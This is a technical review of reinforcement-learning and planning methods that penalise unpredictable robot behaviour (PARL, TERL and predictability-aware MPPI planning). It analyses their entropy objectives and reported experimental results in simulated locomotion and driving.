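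A car that enters a roundabout without adjusting to the traffic is easy to predict but may well be more dangerous. The episodes became shorter and much more variable in length, which is consistent with more crashes, though the table does not report crashes. The entropy penalty depends on how uncertain the next state is, not on how bad it is. Only the task reward makes the agent avoid collisions, and a large k reduces that reward's influence.

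### Walking bodies and the cost of a larger penalty

Jarne Ornia and colleagues then tested PAPPO in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, on a two-legged walker, a four-legged ant and a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah. For each setting, they trained ten agents independently and ran each for 50 episodes. They tested every agent both with sampled actions, as in training, and with the mean action at every step. All rows of the table except the first use mean actions.

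| Agent | Walker reward | Walker entropy rate | Ant reward | Ant entropy rate | Half-cheetah reward | Half-cheetah entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, sampled actions | 2,466 ± 1,330 | 1.19 ± 0.40 | 2,459 ± 1,412 | 0.80 ± 0.27 | 4,151 ± 1,645 | 1.01 ± 0.34 |
| PPO | 3,145 ± 1,428 | 0.74 ± 0.43 | 3,014 ± 1,525 | 0.52 ± 0.38 | 5,192 ± 1,181 | 0.82 ± 0.31 |
| PAPPO, k = 0.05 | 3,414 ± 1,062 | −0.16 ± 0.79 | 3,185 ± 1,491 | 0.27 ± 0.54 | 5,116 ± 1,178 | 0.27 ± 0.54 |
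| PAPPO, k = 0.1 | 2,279 ± 1,353 | −0.20 ± 0.58 | 2,634 ± 1,336 | −0.41 ± 2.17 | 5,342 ± 1,215 | 0.11 ± 0.26 |
| PAPPO, k = 0.25 | 1,794 ± 1,331 | −1.51 ± 1.84 | 1,612 ± 964 | −4.77 ± 3.83 | 5,687 ± 1,096 | −0.37 ± 0.40 |
| PAPPO, k = 0.5 | 1,212 ± 1,201 | −1.98 ± 1.12 | 1,218 ± 1,129 | −6.44 ± 2.53 | 4,463 ± 1,740 | −0.97 ± 0.96 |

The first two rows describe the same trained agents. Switching from sampled to mean actions raised their reward by 23% to 28% and lowered their entropy score on all three bodies without any new training, so an operator who wants a more predictable robot should try this first. For the ant, the switch lowered the score more than the smallest penalty did. Ordinary PPO with mean actions scored 0.52, while PAPPO at k = 0.05 with sampled actions scored 0.66. On the other two bodies, the smallest penalty lowered the score more, and using both methods lowered it further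 still.

Whether PARL's policies are "near-optimal", the term used in the paper's abstract, depends on k and on the body. At k = 0.05, rewards stayed within 10% of PPO's on all three bodies. At k = 0.5, the walker and the ant kept about 40% of their reward, while the half-cheetah kept 86%.

Some of the agents with a penalty earned more than PPO, such as the ant at k = 0.05 and the half-cheetah at k = 0.25, but the differences are small compared with the spreads. The ant earned 171 points more than PPO, and the standard error of that comparison is about 670 with ten agents on each side, if the spreads mainly reflect differences between agents. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest that ordinary training leads to needlessly complex movements in these tasks and that the penalty discourages them, which may be true.

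The ant at k = 0.5 seems to have become predictable by hardly moving. The usual version of this task gives 1 point per step for staying upright, on top of the reward for moving forward. This ant stayed up for 986 steps on average, so most of its 1,218 points came from staying upright and only about 230 from everything else. The PPO ant stayed up for 808 steps and scored about 2,200 points beyond that. The half-cheetah gets no reward for staying upright, so it gains nothing by standing still, which may be why it kept most of its reward.

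Plots of the trajectories are consistent with this. In an earlier version of the paper, Jarne Ornia and colleagues say that the penalised walkers and ants stay in a very small region of the possible states. They take the tighter clusters as a sign of lower uncertainty. But, as with SMiRL's reward, a tight cluster shows only that the agent visits few states, not how predictably it moves between them.

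### A score for behaviour that has no randomness

MuJoCo is deterministic, so a given state and action always lead to the same next state. If the agent also always takes the mean action, nothing is random after the start of the episode, and the true entropy rate is zero. This applies to every row of the table except the first, yet the scores in those rows range from −6.44 to 0.82.

Differences in entropy rate cannot explain this range. The scores come from the agents' own dynamics models, and because the environment has no randomness, all of the squared error is model error. Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that PARL would have no effect here if the models were perfect. They argue that the penalty moves agents towards simpler trajectories, which models can learn more easily.

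This makes some sense. People watching a robot also have imperfect models of it and cannot measure its state exactly. Small errors grow faster when a body moves erratically than when it moves smoothly, so a trajectory that is easy for a network to learn may also be easier for a person to follow. However, the experiments do not test this, and there are reasons for caution.

Each agent's model learns from that agent's own experience, so an agent might score well because its movements are regular or because it happened to train a more accurate model. The penalty also rewards the agent for repeating movements its model already knows, which makes the model more accurate for those movements and increases the gain from repeating them. The model also receives the agent's action as an input, but someone watching the robot does not see that action.

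The scale of the movement also affects the score. If a body moves twice as fast and its model makes the same percentage error, the squared error is four times as large, and the printed formula gives a score 1.39 higher. Slower bodies therefore tend to score better even if they are no more regular. The score also depends on the unit of measurement, so a negative score has no special meaning. A forecast with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres has an entropy of −0.88 nats if the unit is the metre and 3.72 nats if it is the centimetre. One can compare scores within a task, but not between tasks such as the highway and the walker.

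A stricter test would train a new forecaster for each agent, using the same design and amount of data, give it only past states, and measure its errors on new episodes. Other researchers could run this test because Jarne Ornia and colleagues have published the trained agents behind their results.

### PASAC compared with RPC and DDPG

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also used MuJoCo to compare PASAC with other algorithms that learn from stored data. These were DDPG, whose policy is deterministic, and RPC, which penalises agents for using information from their observations. They trained five agents for each setting, except for the DDPG ant, where the results varied so much that they trained ten and reported the best one.

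| Method | Ant reward | Ant entropy rate | Half-cheetah reward | Half-cheetah entropy rate | Hopper reward | Hopper entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 1,371 ± 757 | 4.14 ± 0.91 | 10,830 ± 1,317 | 3.84 ± 0.10 | 1,080 ± 640 | 0.89 ± 0.23 |
| PASAC, k = 0.5 | 5,236 ± 1,268 | −0.27 ± 0.44 | 11,015 ± 816 | 0.07 ± 0.22 | 2,645 ± 1,140 | −3.69 ± 0.24 |
| PASAC, k = 1 | 6,173 ± 443 | −0.70 ± 0.12 | 11,134 ± 1,399 | −0.02 ± 0.21 | 1,557 ± 947 | −4.28 ± 0.30 |
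| RPC, 2 bits | 2,085 ± 674 | 1.81 ± 0.56 | 5,105 ± 471 | 2.94 ± 0.12 | 2,667 ± 1,091 | 0.98 ± 0.15 |
| RPC, 5 bits | 5,640 ± 497 | 1.92 ± 0.12 | 6,004 ± 666 | 2.55 ± 0.17 | 2,457 ± 1,237 | 1.19 ± 0.09 |

PASAC had by far the lowest entropy score on each body, and it also earned the highest average reward on the ant and half-cheetah. The half-cheetah gives the best evidence for PARL in these experiments because PASAC and DDPG earned about the same reward there, so PASAC cannot have lowered its entropy score merely by standing still. Its score was almost 4 lower than DDPG's, which corresponds to a typical forecast error about one-seventh as large.

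DDPG's results show again that the score does not measure randomness. DDPG's policy is deterministic, so its true entropy rate in a deterministic simulator is zero, but it has the highest score in the table on both the ant and the half-cheetah.

The comparison lacks the most useful baseline, SAC without the predictability penalty. PASAC is SAC with that penalty added, so only a run with k = 0 could show how much of PASAC's low score comes from the penalty. Comparing the two values of k gives a partial answer. Doubling k lowered the score by 0.43 on the ant, 0.09 on the half-cheetah and 0.59 on the hopper. These drops are far smaller than the gap between PASAC and the other methods, some of which may come from SAC itself or from differences in how well the models learned.

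On the hopper, the larger penalty also lowered the average reward by 41% and the average episode length from 740 steps to 479. A hopper's episode ends early when it falls, so these agents fell sooner even though their movements were easier to predict. As with the cars in the roundabout, the penalty favours predictable behaviour whether or not it succeeds at the task.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe the comparison with RPC as only qualitative, because RPC does not aim to reduce the entropy rate. They also switched off RPC's encoder and used the state itself as the representation, so that both methods would predict the same thing. Without the encoder, RPC cannot save bits by ignoring irrelevant details, and mainly penalises transitions that are unlikely under its model. This is close to PARL's penalty, but RPC adjusts the penalty's weight to meet its limit on bits, while PASAC keeps its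 weight k fixed.

The researchers expected simpler policies to have lower entropy rates, but the results only partly support this. The tighter budget of 2 bits gave a lower entropy-rate score than the 5-bit budget on the ant and the hopper, but a higher one on the half-cheetah.

### Exploration and other limits

An agent that avoids uncertainty might never discover the best way to do its task. Jarne Ornia and colleagues reply that, in theory, their assumptions guarantee that the agent can reach every state from every other under any policy, so it will eventually visit them all. In practice, the dynamics model is inaccurate for much of early training, which makes the entropy signal noisy, and they argue that this noise encourages exploration.

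Neither reply settles the matter. "Eventually" can mean far longer than any training run, particularly in the continuous tasks. Early model errors are also not purely random, because a network usually predicts worst in situations it has rarely met. The penalty is therefore largest in the unfamiliar situations an agent needs to explore. Some exploration methods do the reverse and reward agents for prediction errors. The delay before the penalty begins and the model's head start should reduce the problem, and at small values of k the agents learned the tasks about as well as PPO.

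The researchers also acknowledge that training is harder to set up, because the agent has to learn a policy, a dynamics model and two value functions at the same time, and each depends on the others. They add that avoiding high-entropy behaviour can keep an agent from the best solution.

PARL also assumes that the agent can observe the full state. If a delivery robot has poor sensors, errors in their readings affect its choices, so its trajectory varies even when its policy and the floor are perfectly reliable. The entropy rate then depends on the sensors as well as on the policy and the environment, and is much harder to estimate. Jarne Ornia and colleagues leave this case to future work.

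## Penalising hard-to-explain actions: trajectory entropy reinforcement learning, 2025

PARL penalises uncertainty about a robot's next state. Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning (TERL), which You and colleagues posted in May 2025, penalises the uncertainty that remains about a robot's actions after an observer has seen the states it passed through. They reason that actions that take few bits to describe have fewer needless variations, so the agent should cope better with noise and other disturbances.

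The TERL paper identifies weaknesses in two earlier methods that TERL is meant to avoid. RPC limits how much information an agent takes from its observations, which can reduce reward. The sequence model of Saanum and colleagues predicts actions from earlier actions alone, so it makes large errors whenever an agent responds to its surroundings. TERL lets the agent respond freely. If an uneven floor keeps pushing a robot sideways and the robot steers back each time, its commands look random to a compression program, but they can be predicted from the robot's position, so TERL should not penalise them.

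Zhan and colleagues also use the term "trajectory entropy", but for a sum of action entropies that their method holds to a budget.

### Turning the entropy into a reward

In TERL, an encoder network turns each state x into a description z of 30 numbers, and the policy chooses an action u based on z. Over n steps, the agent maximises

expected total reward − α H(u₁, …, uₙ₋₁ | z₁, …, zₙ),

where α sets the weight of the penalty. The agent cannot calculate this entropy directly, because it does not know the true distribution p of actions given descriptions. You and colleagues therefore train a second network to give an approximate distribution q. For any q,

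−E[log q] = H(u₁, …, uₙ₋₁ | z₁, …, zₙ) + D(p, q),

where D(p, q) is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to q. As with the average surprise in SMiRL, the left side is an upper limit on the entropy, and the limit gets tighter as q improves.

The network predicts one action at a time from the current description z, the next description z′ and the previous action u⁻. The logarithm of the whole sequence's probability is then a sum over steps, and each step's share can go into the reward:

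r + α log q(u | z, z′, u⁻).

Actions are continuous motor commands, and q is a normal distribution for each motor. If the standard deviation of q matches the network's typical error, an error of 0.5 gives an average log q of −0.73 per motor, and an error of 0.1 gives 0.88. The agent therefore receives 1.61α more reward per motor at each step if the network can infer its commands with one-fifth the error.

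### Explaining an action after the fact

The network q sees the next state, so it infers the action afterwards instead of forecasting it. Suppose the parcel robot tosses a coin at a junction and turns left. Anyone who then sees it in the left corridor knows which command it chose, but a person waiting at the junction could not have predicted it.

The chain rule for entropy shows how TERL's penalty relates to PARL's. If the encoder loses no information, the uncertainty about a full record of states and actions splits into two parts:

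H(states, actions) = H(states) + H(actions | states).

Jarne Ornia and colleagues aim to reduce the first part, measured per step, and TERL penalises the second. At a single state x, with action U and next state Y, the same rule gives

H(U | x) + H(Y | x, U) = H(Y | x) + H(U | x, Y).

From left to right, the terms are the policy's randomness, PARL's surrogate averaged over actions, the local entropy, and TERL's penalty. The table gives their values in bits for four situations. The last situation reuses the two commands, each 90% reliable, from the example of PARL's surrogate.

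| Situation | Policy's randomness | PARL's surrogate | Local entropy | TERL's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between two dry corridors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin toss between two arms to push a door | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One command on a slippery ramp | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin toss between two unreliable commands | 1 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.47 |

TERL gives its largest penalty to the robot that pushes a door with a randomly chosen arm, even though the robot's next state is certain. It does not penalise the robot that chooses between corridors by coin toss or the one that slips on the ramp, although the next state is unpredictable in both cases.

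When each pair of successive states reveals the action, the exact penalty cannot distinguish erratic policies from regular ones, because the entropy is the same for every policy. It is zero for discrete actions and minus infinity for continuous ones. Simulated walking bodies come close to this case. Their physics is deterministic and a motor command changes the joint velocities, so two successive full states will usually reveal the command. The remaining penalty comes largely from details the encoder drops and from the network's errors. It may still favour regular movement, because a network can learn to decode a repeated gait more easily than an erratic one, but this effect depends on the network, not on the entropy in the objective.

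### An entropy bonus in the same reward

TERL is built on SAC and repeats the following steps:

1. The agent acts and stores each transition in a buffer.
2. It draws 256 stored transitions, along with the action before each one, and adds α log q to their rewards.
3. It updates the critic using these modified rewards.
4. It updates the policy, the encoder and q together on one objective.

The agent cannot change the actions in the buffer, so it learns to choose easily explained actions through the critic's value estimates.

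You and colleagues kept SAC's entropy bonus, −β log π(u | z), where β is SAC's temperature. With full states, the bonus and the exact penalty together average

β H(U | x) − α H(U | x, Y) = (β − α) H(U | x) + α I(U; Y | x),

where I(U; Y | x) is the mutual information between the action and the next state. When β is larger than α, both terms on the right reward randomness. The first rewards random actions, and the second gives extra reward when the random choice shows in the robot's movement. A robot that tosses a fair coin between two corridors collects the whole bonus, β per bit, while one that tosses a coin between its arms collects β − α.

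In the experiments, β started at 0.1 and was adjusted during training, while α was 0.00001 on five tasks and 0.0001 on the sixth. The bonus therefore began with at least a thousand times the weight of the penalty. The mutual information is also the term that PARL's surrogate leaves out of the local entropy, so TERL's exact objective would reward the randomness that PARL's surrogate omits rather than correct for it.

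If α and β were equal, the two terms would combine into α log(q/π), a reward that others use to make agents explore. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) uses this kind of log ratio to estimate empowerment, the largest mutual information an agent can create between its actions and later states. An empowered agent can bring about many distinguishable futures, but someone trying to anticipate its behaviour would usually prefer it to have fewer. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) tested an approximation of empowerment in worlds of up to 400 states, and it rated the same places highest as an exact calculation did.

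### Scores on six simulated tasks

You et al. (2025) compared TERL with SAC, RPC and LZ-SAC on six movement tasks. They trained 20 agents per method on each task, each for a million steps. They ran RPC with its original code and in their own version, which they built on the same SAC code as TERL. The table gives average scores with 90% confidence intervals.

| Task | TERL | SAC | RPC, same code base | RPC, original code | LZ-SAC |
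|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 Walk | 137 ± 19 | 85 ± 17 | 26 ± 5 | 34 ± 12 | 5 ± 1 |
| Hopper Stand | 920 ± 19 | 683 ± 114 | 568 ± 96 | 476 ± 101 | 593 ± 88 |
| Walker Walk | 972 ± 2 | 962 ± 7 | 940 ± 21 | 951 ± 2 | 939 ± 26 |
| Cheetah Run | 842 ± 31 | 811 ± 36 | 772 ± 57 | 636 ± 10 | 787 ± 17 |
| Humanoid Walk | 479 ± 52 | 317 ± 93 | 53 ± 48 | 2 ± 1 | 1 ± 0 |
| Quadruped Walk | 918 ± 26 | 738 ± 93 | 842 ± 77 | 598 ± 108 | 595 ± 110 |

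TERL had the highest average on every task. You et al. claim a large margin over SAC on five of the six, but the table supports this for four. The intervals overlap on Cheetah Run, and the difference on Walker Walk is only 10 points.

The H1 result compares agents that mostly fail. The task, from *HumanoidBench* (2024), is to walk at about 1 metre per second without falling, and a score of 700 counts as success. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an average of 845 on this task for its own algorithm after a million simulator steps, and 651 on Humanoid Walk. Its set-up differs somewhat, since each action lasts for two steps, but TERL's scores of 137 on the H1 task and 479 on Humanoid Walk leave plenty of room for improvement.

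It is unclear how the penalty could have produced TERL's lead over SAC. On Humanoid Walk, where an agent can earn up to 1,000 points for the task in a 1,000-step episode, the lead was 162 points. If training reduced the network's typical error from 0.5 to 0.1 for all 21 motors, this would add about 0.34 points per episode at α = 0.00001.

Part of the lead may come from the encoder. You and colleagues describe SAC as TERL with α set to zero but do not state whether their SAC agents also had TERL's three-layer encoder. Network design can matter on these tasks. In *Hyperspherical Normalization*, wider critic networks improved three related algorithms on a group of tasks that included Humanoid Walk. Training TERL with its encoder and α = 0 would show how much the penalty contributes.

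Another possible explanation for SAC's low score on the humanoid is its entropy bonus. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) argue in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* that such bonuses can mislead learning on difficult control tasks that algorithms without them can solve. But TERL has the same bonus and offsets very little of it, which counts against this explanation.

Tuning may also have favoured TERL. You and colleagues tried two values of α on every task but report no similar search for the other methods. LZ-SAC had matched or beaten SAC in tests by Saanum and colleagues, who tuned the weight of its penalty and, on some tasks, how long the agent held each action.

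### Changes in weight and noise

Next, You and colleagues tested the trained agents under conditions not seen in training, either scaling gravity to change the body's weight or adding random noise to the actions or observations. The table shows what percentage of its undisturbed score each method kept, averaged over the six tasks.

| Disturbance | TERL | RPC | LZ-SAC | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
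| Weight × 0.5 | 75.5 | 73.7 | 66.0 | 69.7 |
| Weight × 1.5 | 80.3 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 73.2 |
| Action noise of 0.15 | 97.0 | 96.3 | 87.0 | 95.6 |
| Action noise of 0.30 | 90.1 | 90.7 | 68.4 | 89.1 |
| Observation noise of 0.04 | 92.9 | 91.9 | 83.9 | 90.7 |
| Observation noise of 0.10 | 78.8 | 79.9 | 73.1 | 77.7 |

TERL kept 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points more of its score than RPC under every change in weight and at every noise level except the highest of each kind, where RPC kept more. The percentages have no error bars, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. TERL's advantage over SAC was clearest when the weight changed, at 2.3 to 7.1 points.

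TERL looks much stronger in the paper's plots, which scale every score by the best method's score on that task. With action noise of 0.30, TERL scores 0.89 and RPC 0.56. Most of that gap was already there without noise, since each method kept about 90% of its own undisturbed score.

### Compressed file size as a measure of regularity

To measure how regular the movements were, You and colleagues recorded 30 runs of each trained agent, rounded all states and actions to one decimal place, and compressed the files with bzip2. They left out H1 Walk because its episodes vary in length. TERL produced the smallest files on average across the other five tasks.

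Like LZ4, bzip2 saves space when a recording repeats itself. Shuffling the time steps of a regular gait would make the compressed file larger without changing how often each value occurs. Compressed size therefore depends on the order of the steps, which the entropy of visited states does not measure.

File size also differs from the entropy rate. The digits of π follow a fixed rule, so their entropy rate is zero, but they contain no repetition that bzip2 can exploit. A deterministic robot with a complicated gait poses the same difficulty. In this respect, file size may be closer to how hard the robot is for a newcomer to predict, since people can also notice repetition without knowing the robot's policy, but You and colleagues did not test this with people.

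Rounding adds a bias towards small movements. If a joint swings between −0.04 and 0.04, its recorded values all round to zero, while the same motion made 20 times larger produces a varied record. An agent that barely moves can therefore produce a very small file.

Saanum and colleagues show that a two-legged walker's actions become more compressible as it learns, so agents that have learned a task better may produce smaller files even without a penalty. TERL's agents had the highest scores on all five tasks, so their smaller files do not prove that the penalty made their actions more regular.

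A comparison of TERL agents trained with different penalties on Walker Walk is more direct:

| α | File size relative to α = 0.0001 |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 ± 0.03 |

Raising α tenfold left the file size almost unchanged, but raising it a hundredfold halved it. At α = 0.01, making all six motors' commands five times easier to infer would be worth about 97 points per 1,000 steps, enough to compete with the task reward. You and colleagues do not report the scores of the agents trained with the two larger penalties, so these walkers may have found a steadier gait or partly stopped walking. The main experiments used α = 0.0001 on this task and 0.00001 on the others, far below the level at which the penalty visibly changed file size.

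They also plotted actions and gaits from Walker Walk. TERL's walker repeats a clear four-phase cycle, bringing its legs together, lifting the left leg, moving forward and then moving the right leg, while SAC's walker moves erratically. The plots agree with the file sizes, but Walker Walk was the only task in the main experiments that used the larger of the two penalties.

### Poker, people and physical robots

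You and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for simple behaviour can hurt performance on tasks that require unpredictability, such as poker. A player whose bluffs follow a pattern will lose to an opponent who spots it. If the state includes the betting so far, the exact penalty would still let a player bluff at random, because each bet can be read from the next state. The approximate penalty could discourage some bets if the network inferred them poorly and the player learned to avoid them.

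You and colleagues name two goals for future work: applying the method to tasks in which people interact with machines, and finding a way to set α without an extensive search. They ran all their experiments in simulation. They have posted only one version of the paper, and no journal or conference version seems to have appeared. No one seems to have tested TERL on a physical robot or compared it with PARL, which the paper does not cite. A comparison would have to measure how accurately the next state can be forecast as well as file size, because an agent can make its past actions easier to explain without making its next move easier to predict.

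## Predictable to whom: planning with another agent's forecast

PARL and TERL judge a robot's behaviour by its own statistics, or by models trained on its own experience. The people and machines around the robot use forecasts of their own, which may be wrong. Suppose the robot does y with probability q(y), and an observer gave y a probability of p(y) beforehand. The observer's average surprise is

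−Σ q(y) log p(y) = H(q) + D(q, p), summed over the possible actions y,

where H(q) is the entropy of the robot's behaviour and D(q, p) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to p. SMiRL and TERL rest on the same identity, with the agent's own estimate in place of the observer model p. The table gives all quantities in bits.

| Robot | Observer's forecast | Entropy | Divergence | Average surprise |
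|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | Right 90% | 0 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| Goes left 80% of the time | Left 80% | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Goes left 80% of the time | Right 90% | 0.72 | 1.97 | 2.69 |
| Always goes right | Right 90% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The robot that always goes left is perfectly regular, yet it surprises its observer more than four times as much as the erratic robot in the second row. Minimising entropy lowers only the first term of the identity and can raise the total. If the robot in the third row always went left, its entropy would fall to zero, but the observer's surprise would rise from 2.69 to 3.32 bits. Two robots that meet once at a junction cannot remove the divergence because they have no time to learn each other's habits.

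### A penalty for departing from the forecast

A robot that moves among others usually has a model for predicting where they will go. In *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination* (2024, revised 2025), Chiva Gil, Mustafa and colleagues have the robot run this model on itself as well. The robot treats the result as an estimate of what the others expect it to do, and its planner adds a penalty of λ times the divergence between its plan and that forecast. The method plans each movement as the robot goes along, so it needs no reinforcement learning. Two of the four researchers, Jarne Ornia and Alonso-Mora, also worked on PARL.

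They derive the penalty from a quantity that control theorists call free energy:

F = −λ log E[ exp(−S(x)/λ) ], averaged over trajectories x drawn from the forecast p,

where S(x) is the cost of a trajectory, such as its distance from the goal. F is low when the forecast gives high probability to cheap trajectories. The robot does not choose its trajectories by drawing from p, however, so the next step rewrites the average in terms of the robot's own plan q:

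F = −λ log E[ exp(−S(x)/λ) p(x)/q(x) ], averaged over q.

Because the logarithm is concave, taking it inside the average can only lower the result. Multiplying by −λ reverses the inequality:

F ≤ E[S(x)] + λ D(q, p), with the average again over q.

The right-hand side is the robot's planning objective. Its first term is the ordinary cost of the plan, and its second is the predictability penalty.

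Chiva Gil and colleagues say that this limit is lowest when the plan, the forecast and the lowest-cost behaviour all coincide. This is an ideal case, because the robot cannot choose the forecast. For a given forecast, the best plan makes each trajectory's probability proportional to p(x) exp(−S(x)/λ). If going left and going right have equal cost, and the forecast gives going right a 90% probability, the best plan goes right only 90% of the time. This is because D(q, p) equals the average surprise minus the entropy of the plan, so the penalty on divergence contains an entropy bonus of the same weight. With a uniform forecast, the entropy bonus is the only part of the penalty that affects the choice, and the formula becomes that of SAC's optimal policy.

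In practice the robot has little room to randomise in this way, because it represents each planned position by a narrow normal distribution. If the designer fixes that width, the plan's entropy is fixed, and the penalty changes only with the observer's surprise. If the forecast is also normal, with standard deviation σ, moving the plan a distance d from the forecast adds d²/(2σ²) nats. A plan one metre off adds 2 nats when σ is half a metre and 0.125 nats when σ is two metres, so the robot follows the forecast closely when σ is small and largely ignores it when σ is large.

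Active inference, a theory of how living things act, also uses the term "free energy", but with a different target. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes planning by minimizing a quantity that includes the divergence between the states a plan is expected to reach and the states the agent prefers. This divergence does not depend on an observer's expectations.

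### Two directions for the divergence

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is not symmetric, and the paper writes it in both orders. The derivation and the planning cost use D(q, p), which averages over the robot's plan. The passage on estimating the penalty by sampling uses D(p, q), which averages over the forecast. The two values are equal for normal distributions of equal width, but they can differ greatly when the forecast contains several possible futures.

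Suppose an observer thinks a robot is equally likely to pass one metre to the left or one metre to the right of an obstacle. The observer's forecast for each side has a standard deviation of 25 centimetres, as does the robot's plan.

| Plan | D(q, p) in nats | D(p, q) in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | 0.7 | 15.3 |
| Go straight down the middle | 5.4 | 7.3 |

D(q, p) favours a plan that picks a side, while D(p, q) favours one in the middle, which is not too far from either possibility even though the observer hardly ever expects the robot to be there. Only D(q, p) follows from the free-energy bound, and only D(q, p) measures how surprising the plan is. Two of the four experiments use forecasts with several possible futures, so anyone rebuilding the method would have to choose between the two versions.

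### Choosing a plan by sampling

The planner, called Model Predictive Path Integral control, doesn't need to calculate gradients, which suits forecasting models that are hard to differentiate. At each time step, it does the following:

1. It takes a first guess at the next sequence of commands, usually the previous plan shifted forward by one step.
2. It adds random noise to this guess to produce many candidate sequences, and simulates where each would take the robot.
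3. It calculates the cost of each candidate, including the predictability penalty.
4. It averages the candidates, giving each a weight proportional to exp(−J/τ), where J is the candidate's cost and τ is a temperature.

With τ = 1, candidates that cost 10, 11 and 14 get weights of 72%, 27% and 1%. The paper uses λ for both this temperature and the predictability weight, although they serve different purposes.

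Forecasts change as new observations arrive, so the planner also multiplies the penalty k steps ahead by γᵏ. At γ = 0.6, a departure from the forecast five steps ahead counts 8% as much as an immediate one.

### A robot whose observer is mistaken

In the first experiment, a simulated robot has to reach goal B, but its observer starts out 70% sure that it is heading for goal A. The observer expects a steady path to one goal or the other and updates its belief by Bayes' rule after every movement. Chiva Gil and colleagues varied λ and compared the resulting paths with the path from an existing planner designed for legibility.

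The observer came to believe in the right goal more slowly as λ increased. At λ = 20 and λ = 40, the robot never reached that goal. The robot first moved as the observer expected, which strengthened the observer's mistaken belief and increased the penalty for pursuing the true goal. Once the predicted paths to A and B separate, a step along the path to B carries 1.7 bits of surprise for an observer who gives B a probability of 30%, and 4.3 bits for one who gives it 5%.

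The legible planner does the opposite and tries to change the observer's belief early. Chiva Gil and colleagues see an advantage in their more gradual approach because it does not rely on the robot conveying its intention. They describe the robot as gently guiding the observer towards the correct belief, but this is true only for moderate values of λ. The penalty compares the plan with the observer's present forecast, so it does not reward the robot for correcting that forecast.

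### Robots that use the same forecaster

The method is more useful when several robots have to make the same choice and it matters little which. For example, robots that swap places across a square can all pass on the left or all pass on the right, but a mix of the two causes trouble. If they all use the same forecasting model and avoid departing from its forecasts, the model's slight bias toward one side becomes a convention.

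Chiva Gil and colleagues tested this in three layouts, with 50 runs at each setting. A game-theoretic program forecast how the robots would jointly resolve the conflict over the next 20 steps. The baseline was the same planner with λ = 0, which still used the forecasts to avoid other robots but not to evaluate its own plan. The main measure was "planning effort", the average amount by which a robot revises its plan from one step to the next.

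| Layout | Planning effort, λ = 0 | λ = 2.5 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetrical swap | 2.12 ± 1.00 | 0.52 ± 0.16 | 0.50 ± 0.15 |
| Asymmetrical swap | 0.88 ± 0.49 | 0.29 ± 0.18 | 0.19 ± 0.16 |
| Double crossing | 0.97 ± 0.42 | 0.39 ± 0.12 | 0.31 ± 0.12 |

The smaller penalty cut planning effort by 60% to 76%, and doubling the penalty produced a smaller further reduction. The robots also turned and accelerated less than with no penalty. In the symmetrical swap, average acceleration fell from 0.209 to 0.038 metres per second squared at λ = 2.5. The penalty eliminated violations of the safety limits, which had occurred once or twice in each layout.

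The third experiment took place on simulated roads, with a neural network supplying the forecasts. Cars met at a T-junction or where two lanes merged. Each setting was run 30 times with slightly different starting positions and speeds.

| Scenario | λ | Deadlocks | Distance travelled (m) | Planning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction | 0 | 30% | 30.2 | 1.37 ± 1.13 |
| T-junction | 2.5 | 0% | 51.2 | 2.32 ± 0.31 |
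| T-junction | 5 | 0% | 47.0 | 2.51 ± 0.76 |
| Lane merge | 0 | 73.3% | 46.9 | 2.08 ± 0.79 |
| Lane merge | 2.5 | 0% | 75.8 | 3.51 ± 0.56 |
| Lane merge | 5 | 0% | 69.9 | 3.32 ± 0.76 |

Without the penalty, the cars often stopped and waited for each other, and each hesitation led the model to predict more hesitation. With the penalty, the deadlocks disappeared, and in the lane merge the merging car consistently gave way, as human drivers usually do. That rule came from the network, which had learned from data, and was not programmed into the planner.

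Planning effort went up this time. Chiva Gil and colleagues explain that the forecasts did not always follow the road, so the penalty kept pulling the cars off their reference path and they had to correct their course. The deadlocks probably also made the baseline's planning effort look lower, because a stationary car rarely needs to revise its plan.

These two experiments are good evidence that a shared forecast can break ties. They do not include other ways to coordinate, such as a fixed rule to keep right, which might have solved the swapping tasks more simply.

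### Recorded human drivers

The last experiment put one simulated car into scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. The forecasting network, trained on other scenes from the same dataset, predicted three possible futures for up to 11 road users, including the simulated car. Chiva Gil and colleagues chose four scenes that require human-like interaction and ran each one 30 times per setting. The baseline was again the same planner with λ = 0. The values of λ are much larger than before because this planner's costs are on a different scale.

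| Scene | λ | Collisions | Distance travelled (m) | Gap from the human driver's path (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing 1 | 0 | 43.3% | 74.5 | 4.1 |
| Crossing 1 | 75 | 0% | 68.4 | 3.4 |
| Crossing 1 | 120 | 0% | 55.8 | 2.6 |
| Crossing 2 | 0 | 86.6% | 75.8 | 12.7 |
| Crossing 2 | 75 | 0% | 55.4 | 4.6 |
| Crossing 2 | 120 | 23.3% | 37.5 | 2.9 |
| Intersection | 0 | 26.6% | 69.7 | 24.8 |
| Intersection | 75 | 0% | 72.7 | 24.6 |
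| Intersection | 120 | 0% | 71.9 | 19.9 |
| Emergency | 0 | 53.3% | 61.4 | 8.6 |
| Emergency | 75 | 0% | 68.9 | 2.0 |
| Emergency | 120 | 0% | 60.1 | 1.5 |

Over the four scenes, the baseline collided in 63 of 120 runs, while the car with λ = 75 never collided. Slower driving can't fully explain the difference, because the car with λ = 75 travelled farther than the baseline in two of the scenes.

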